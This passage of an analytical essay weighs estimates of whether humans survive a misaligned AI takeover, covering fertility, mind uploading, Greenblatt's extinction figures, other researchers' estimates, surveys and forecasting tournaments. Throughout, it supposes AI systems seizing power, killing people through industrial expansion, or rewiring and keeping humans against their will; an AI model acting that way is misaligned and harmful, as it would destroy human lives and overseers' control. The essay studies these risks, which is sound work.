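Neither number would mean extinction. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the last, the population would take about 1,400 years to fall to ten thousand. With AIs doing the work, a small population needn't be poor, and it would need much less farmland. But people who govern themselves might find it harder to defend their claims on the Earth if they occupied so little of it.

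Birth rates might rise if AI gave people more money, better housing and more free time. Surveys in rich countries often find that people want about two children but have fewer, and many blame a lack of these things. But Finland has long parental leave and cheap childcare, and its fertility rate still fell from about 1.9 children per woman in 2010 to 1.25 in 2024. People who could spend their time however they liked might have more children, or they might spend it on other things.

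AI companions could reduce the population further if people chose them over human partners. If they cut births by a tenth in every generation, the world would have about 160 million people after ten generations instead of 450 million. AI could also raise births by looking after babies at night or letting people have children much later in life. It is too early to tell which effect would be larger.

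Longer lives could make small families almost irrelevant. If nobody died of old age, each new generation would join the earlier ones instead of replacing them. With each generation three-quarters the size of the one before, the total would approach

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 4

times the size of the first generation, less the people who died in accidents.

Even without longer lives, average fertility would probably not stay low everywhere. Suppose 1% of people belong to communities where each generation is 50% larger than the last, which takes about three children per woman. These communities would grow from 80 million to 4.6 billion people in ten generations, while everyone else shrank to about 450 million. The Amish in North America have grown even faster, doubling about every twenty years. But the communities would stop growing if a third of each generation left.

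Low fertility mainly threatens humans who govern themselves, because an AI that kept humans alive and wanted a certain number of them could make up any shortfall itself. Low fertility would still matter for kept humans if the AI respected their wishes and they no longer wanted children.

### People who become something else

Some people would probably choose to stop being human in the ordinary sense by uploading their minds, which could let them keep backups, think faster and never grow old. If births balanced deaths but 1% of the people still living in bodies uploaded themselves each year, about 5% would be left after 300 years, a fall from eight billion to about 390 million. People who think an upload is the same person would not count this decline as deaths.

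People could also change a little at a time. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and desires precisely. A believer might make their faith unshakeable, or decide to obey a religious teacher and to go on wanting to obey. The second change would tend to last, because the believer would not want to undo it. After enough such changes, each made with full consent, people's descendants might have almost nothing in common with them.

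Some of this would happen under pressure rather than by free choice. If officials with improved memories did better than others, ambitious people would have to improve theirs too. Those who refused would be in much the same position relative to enhanced people as humans are relative to AIs.

Uploads could also outvote everyone else. A thousand uploads that doubled their number every year by copying themselves would outnumber eight billion people in 23 years. They wouldn't need crops or clean air, and they might see little reason to reserve so much of the Earth for people who did. Before many people uploaded, a democracy would therefore have to decide whether each copy gets its own vote, and it might want AIs to enforce that decision permanently.

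Kept humans could choose whether to upload only if their keeper allowed it. A keeper that wanted living bodies could forbid uploading, while one that counted uploads as people might encourage it, because uploads would use fewer resources. A kind keeper would presumably let people decide. Some communities would refuse on principle, as the Amish refuse to own cars, and three centuries later most humans still living in bodies might be their descendants.

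## How likely people think survival is

Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that humans go extinct within 300 years. He also expects about half of the people now alive to die, averaged over the ways a takeover might go. Other people's estimates range from a fraction of 1% to around 90%, but many are estimates of different things. Only some are conditional on a takeover, and some count people as lost if they are alive but powerless.

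### Greenblatt's estimate

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if a takeover leads to the death of every human in this universe within 300 years. A reserve of ten thousand people would count as survival. He also wouldn't call it extinction if humans made an informed decision to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman.

He also counts people as dead if an AI has uploaded or drastically rewired them against their will. His 25% could therefore include a future in which humans are biologically alive but rewired. Survivors might consider some of the futures in the other 75% worse than death.

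He begins with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either from their own preferences or because somebody would give them something in return. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because rival AIs are racing. That leaves about a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.80) that the AIs' motive is enough to keep people alive. He also gives a 30% chance of a strong motive, which lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the 68% to 72%. After allowing for the possibility that some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

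| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider harm |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AIs that want people dead or changed | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 25% of people die on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%

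which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Total expected deaths are then 25% + 0.75 × 35%, or about half of humanity. This is an average over very different futures, so it doesn't mean that half of humanity would die in a typical takeover.

### Changing one number

Greenblatt's 15% for extinction through expansion equals the chance he gives to AIs having no motive to spare people. That fits his view that AIs with full power and no such motive would kill everyone. If *m* is the chance that they do have a motive, and his other numbers stay the same, the chance of extinction is

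1 − 0.96 × 0.95 × *m* ≈ 1 − 0.91*m*

One reader of the notes accepted most of the reasoning but couldn't put *m* above 10 to 15%.

| Chance of a motive to spare people | Chance of extinction | Share of people who die, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% (the reader's upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (the reader's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

Doubling either of Greenblatt's two smaller causes of extinction would raise the total only to about 26 or 27%. So people who accept his framework but disagree about extinction are mostly disagreeing about *m*.

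The reader gave a 1% chance that an AI would learn in training to care about people in a way that kept them alive. The reader thought developers would have to get a great deal right to produce such an AI, and that if they did, there would probably be no takeover. If a botched attempt left the AI with some preference about humans, the reader thought crude simulated people who constantly praised the AI would probably satisfy it.

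In that argument, aligning an AI is nearly the same achievement as making it slightly fond of people. Christiano's reasons for expecting AI to be kind without anyone planning it are reasons to treat the two separately. But nobody has measured *m* or knows how to, so Greenblatt's method is compatible with a chance of extinction anywhere from 20% to 90%.

### Four other estimates

Several people who have argued with Greenblatt or with one another have also given numbers.

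| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction | Misaligned AIs take over |
| Christiano | About 50% chance that billions die | AIs take over |
| Soares | Perhaps 90% that people simply end up dead | A misaligned superintelligence has power over people |
| John Clark Levin | 29% chance that everyone dies or a tiny remnant lives as if in a zoo | Superintelligence, with or without a takeover |
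| Barnett | About 5% chance that misaligned AI directly causes extinction | AI changes the world this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did |

Barnett's 5% looks far more optimistic than Greenblatt's 25% partly because it allows for the chance that AIs never take over, while Greenblatt's figure assumes they do. If a takeover were 20% likely, Greenblatt's figure would also come to 5% overall. The two may disagree more about whether AIs will seize power than about what AIs would do with it.

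Christiano's 50% is close to Greenblatt's estimate of deaths, but it isn't an estimate of extinction, since billions could die and billions more survive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. That makes a takeover more likely in his view, but doesn't change how many people he would expect one to kill.

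Soares hadn't tried to work out his confidence carefully, and wasn't sure he would go above 90%. He meant death in the ordinary sense. He allows that an AI might store people's brains and sell copies to aliens, but says most people he meets wouldn't regard the copies as themselves.

Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that if the oceans began to boil, people would fight desperately, and the AI would have to exterminate them or lose. He also expects human defences to collapse suddenly, as when an epidemic fills the hospitals and deaths soar. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board, while few kill around half the people on board.

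The comparison with aircraft seems weak because passengers are all in one cabin, while humans live all over the planet. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people without being precisely targeted. An AI moving people into shelters could also stop at any number it chose.

Levin's full forecast has a 29% chance of extinction or a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He says this implies 89% expected deaths if there is a takeover. The sum works if takeovers are exactly the 37% of cases in which more than 1% of people die, and if the middle group loses half its people on average:

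(29 + 4) / 37 ≈ 89%

But this leaves out takeovers that kill hardly anyone. If a third of the 63% were such takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 57%, close to Greenblatt's figure. Levin's 29% also includes a human zoo, which Greenblatt would count as survival.

Current and former researchers at AI companies gave some higher figures in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported that an Anthropic safety researcher put the risk above 10% within ten years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% but set no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates aren't directly comparable with Greenblatt's 25% because they don't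 assume a takeover has already happened.

### What AI researchers said

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, 2,778 of them replied. Each answered one of three questions about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

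| What the question specified | Answers | Median | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Any future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet it got the higher median estimate. The researchers had assigned the questions to respondents at random, so the difference probably came from the wording or from chance. The difference is also smaller than it looks, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share who say 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

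Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the questions were framed. Another worry is that people who fear AI may have been more likely to reply, especially as only 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* on the method that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that campaigners didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence that the result is right, since many of those respondents were estimating something they had barely considered, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates.

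Estimates vary widely between groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered nearly the same question. Their average before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers aren't independent, because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or polls. More expensive models gave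 somewhat higher figures, and Kauk leaves open whether that reflects any understanding of what such models can do.

### What forecasters said

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 88 superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while AI experts gave 3%. The tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, so a small group of humans kept alive by AI could have counted as extinct there but as survivors for Greenblatt.

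In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed so much. After reading and debating, the participants could explain each other's views well, but their forecasts hardly converged. The worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition didn't cover a future in which an AI kept eight billion people as a dependent stock, provided the economy was large enough.

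The two groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* highlights this long-run agreement. If the risk were spread evenly, these figures would imply about 10% and 14% respectively over three centuries. But the worried group gave a 20% chance of catastrophe before 2100, so they can't have thought the risk was spread evenly. The sceptics may have expected the danger to arrive later.

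In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two speeds of progress.

| AI by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Equal to or better than the best humans at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

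A catastrophe on this scale could leave more than seven billion people alive, so these aren't estimates of extinction risk. But they suggest that an expert who came to expect fast progress might estimate the danger to be five times higher without changing any other belief about AI.

### Reference classes

Much of the disagreement in the 2023 study came from people starting with different reference classes, which are sets of past events similar enough to a new one to suggest how likely it is. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived.

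Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects dozens of reference classes. The estimated chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03% to 4%, depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them. The estimated share of humanity's present resources that AI would control is much higher, between 5% and 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. This evidence suggests that people are much more likely to lose control of a large share of their resources than to die out, just as humans have taken over far more land than they have emptied of other species.

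The classes still need a lot of judgement. One uses past inventions that seemed threatening, none of which has killed everyone. Freitas-Groff applies a standard formula which, after *n* such inventions and no extinctions, puts the chance for the next one at

0.5 / (*n* + 1)

Seven inventions would give 6.25%, and eighty would give 0.6%. Counting nuclear weapons as several inventions instead of one can therefore change the answer, even though the history is the same. The formula also treats a superintelligence like any earlier invention, but people worry about it because no earlier invention could make its own plans. Reference classes are useful here mainly for countering extreme confidence. They make it hard to dismiss the risk as fantasy, but few suggest that extinction is more likely than not.

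### The question nobody asked

None of these surveys included a question about the terms on which survivors would live. The AI Impacts questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a researcher's answer of 5% could refer to everyone dying or to everyone living comfortably without power. If every case came from the kind of takeover Greenblatt describes, applying his 25% would split that 5% into 1.25% for extinction and 3.75% for survival without control. A reader of the 2023 study similarly guessed that extinction was about a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome.

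Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern various scenarios deserved. In one, automation left most people economically powerless, and in another, AIs with the wrong goals reduced people's role in making decisions. More than 30% of respondents thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern. But respondents may have been concerned about a scenario because it seemed likely or because it seemed terrible, so their answers can't be turned into probabilities.

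The thousand-year question came closer, because it was about whether people would rate their own well-being below four out of ten. This would identify a future in which an AI made people miserable, but not one in which it had bred them to be docile and pleased with everything, because they would rate their well-being highly.

### How good the forecasters have been

Forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts somewhat less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054.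 In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems, with a computer-checked proof.

Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts for most of the other tests were also fairly close, though scores on a test of hacking skill were 20 percentage points above the median forecast. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews a detailed forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 and finds that most of its technical predictions held up, but most of its political and cultural ones didn't.

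These errors most weaken low estimates that assume slow progress. The sceptics in the 2023 study thought the world usually changes slowly, but AI has advanced faster than that assumption implied. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that within nine months both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. But a forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will become powerful and still be right about how it will treat people. The superforecasters' mistakes are a reason to raise their 0.38% estimate, but not to adopt 20% or any other particular figure.

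They are even less informative about Greenblatt's 25%, which already assumes that AIs have won. Forecasters improve by checking whether they were right, and no one has observed what a superintelligence does with people it has defeated. His numbers are most useful for showing which belief changes the estimate, and it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 25% and 35% as meaningful.

AI may not fill the gap soon. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But every estimate of survival after a takeover answers a conditional question, which asks what would follow if something else happened first, and researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to such questions.
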